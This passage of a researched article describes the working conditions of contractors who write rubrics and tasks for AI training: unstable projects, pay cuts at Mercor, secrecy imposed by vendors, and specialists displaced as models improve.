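But the method that Scale AI was promoting doesn't need an expert to write criteria. A model writes the rubric from a reference answer, which can come from a stronger model, and then no person contributes expertise to that rubric. Other developers have gone further, and DeepSeek's models now write whole tasks along with the programs that check them. As models do more of this drafting, people's work shifts toward supplying good answers and checking what models have written.

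Contractors also have much less control than the word "architect" suggests. Katya's managers called the customer "the client" and never told her what her criteria were for. Several professionals complained to Dzieza about contradictory instructions from managers who barely understood their fields. Laboratory staff still mostly decide what a model should be good at, as Ouyang and colleagues did in 2022.

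The work also isn't a career ladder. Katya went from writing rubrics to scoring chats in about a week, then back to rubrics for $8 an hour less, and this time she also had to stump the model. Her tasks changed because the client's order did. Hiring a banker to write rubrics and laying off a generalist who rated chats may raise the average skill of the workforce, but neither person has been promoted.

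### Work that stops without notice

The insecurity comes partly from how laboratories use the data. A laboratory might find that its model is weak at chemistry and order a batch of tasks from a vendor, which recruits chemists. When the batch is ready, work stops while the laboratory trains the model on it and looks at the results. The laboratory may then order more of the same tasks, ask for organic chemistry only, or order nothing. If new instructions make each task slower, the original price no longer covers the work, so the vendor cuts pay or demands more speed. A senior employee at one data company told Dzieza that laboratories don't tell vendors their plans and that vendors "inevitably" do the same to contractors.

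In November 2025, Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, then invited them to a new project doing the same work for $16. Contractors have filed three class-action suits accusing the company of treating people as independent while controlling their work like an employer. Mercor replied that project-based work can pause or end at any time, and that many complainants had expected something more like a full-time job. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the same mixture of high rates and easily replaced workers in October 2026, so the problem outlasted that dispute.

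Secrecy makes it harder for contractors to improve their position. They can describe their projects to another employer only in general terms, and if they find out who the client is, they can't tell colleagues. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, argued that this secrecy gives laboratories power over prices, because contractors can't charge for experience they can't prove.

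Specialists also risk losing work as models learn their subject. A linguist with a master's degree had a year of steady work writing rubrics for prompts that models failed. Late in 2025, the models began finding the right papers on every obscure theory or Indigenous language he tried. He had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, but soon struggled to submit even one. Everyone else on the project had the same trouble, and the project closed. When he looked for another, vendors were asking for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers. Five months later, he was still out of work.
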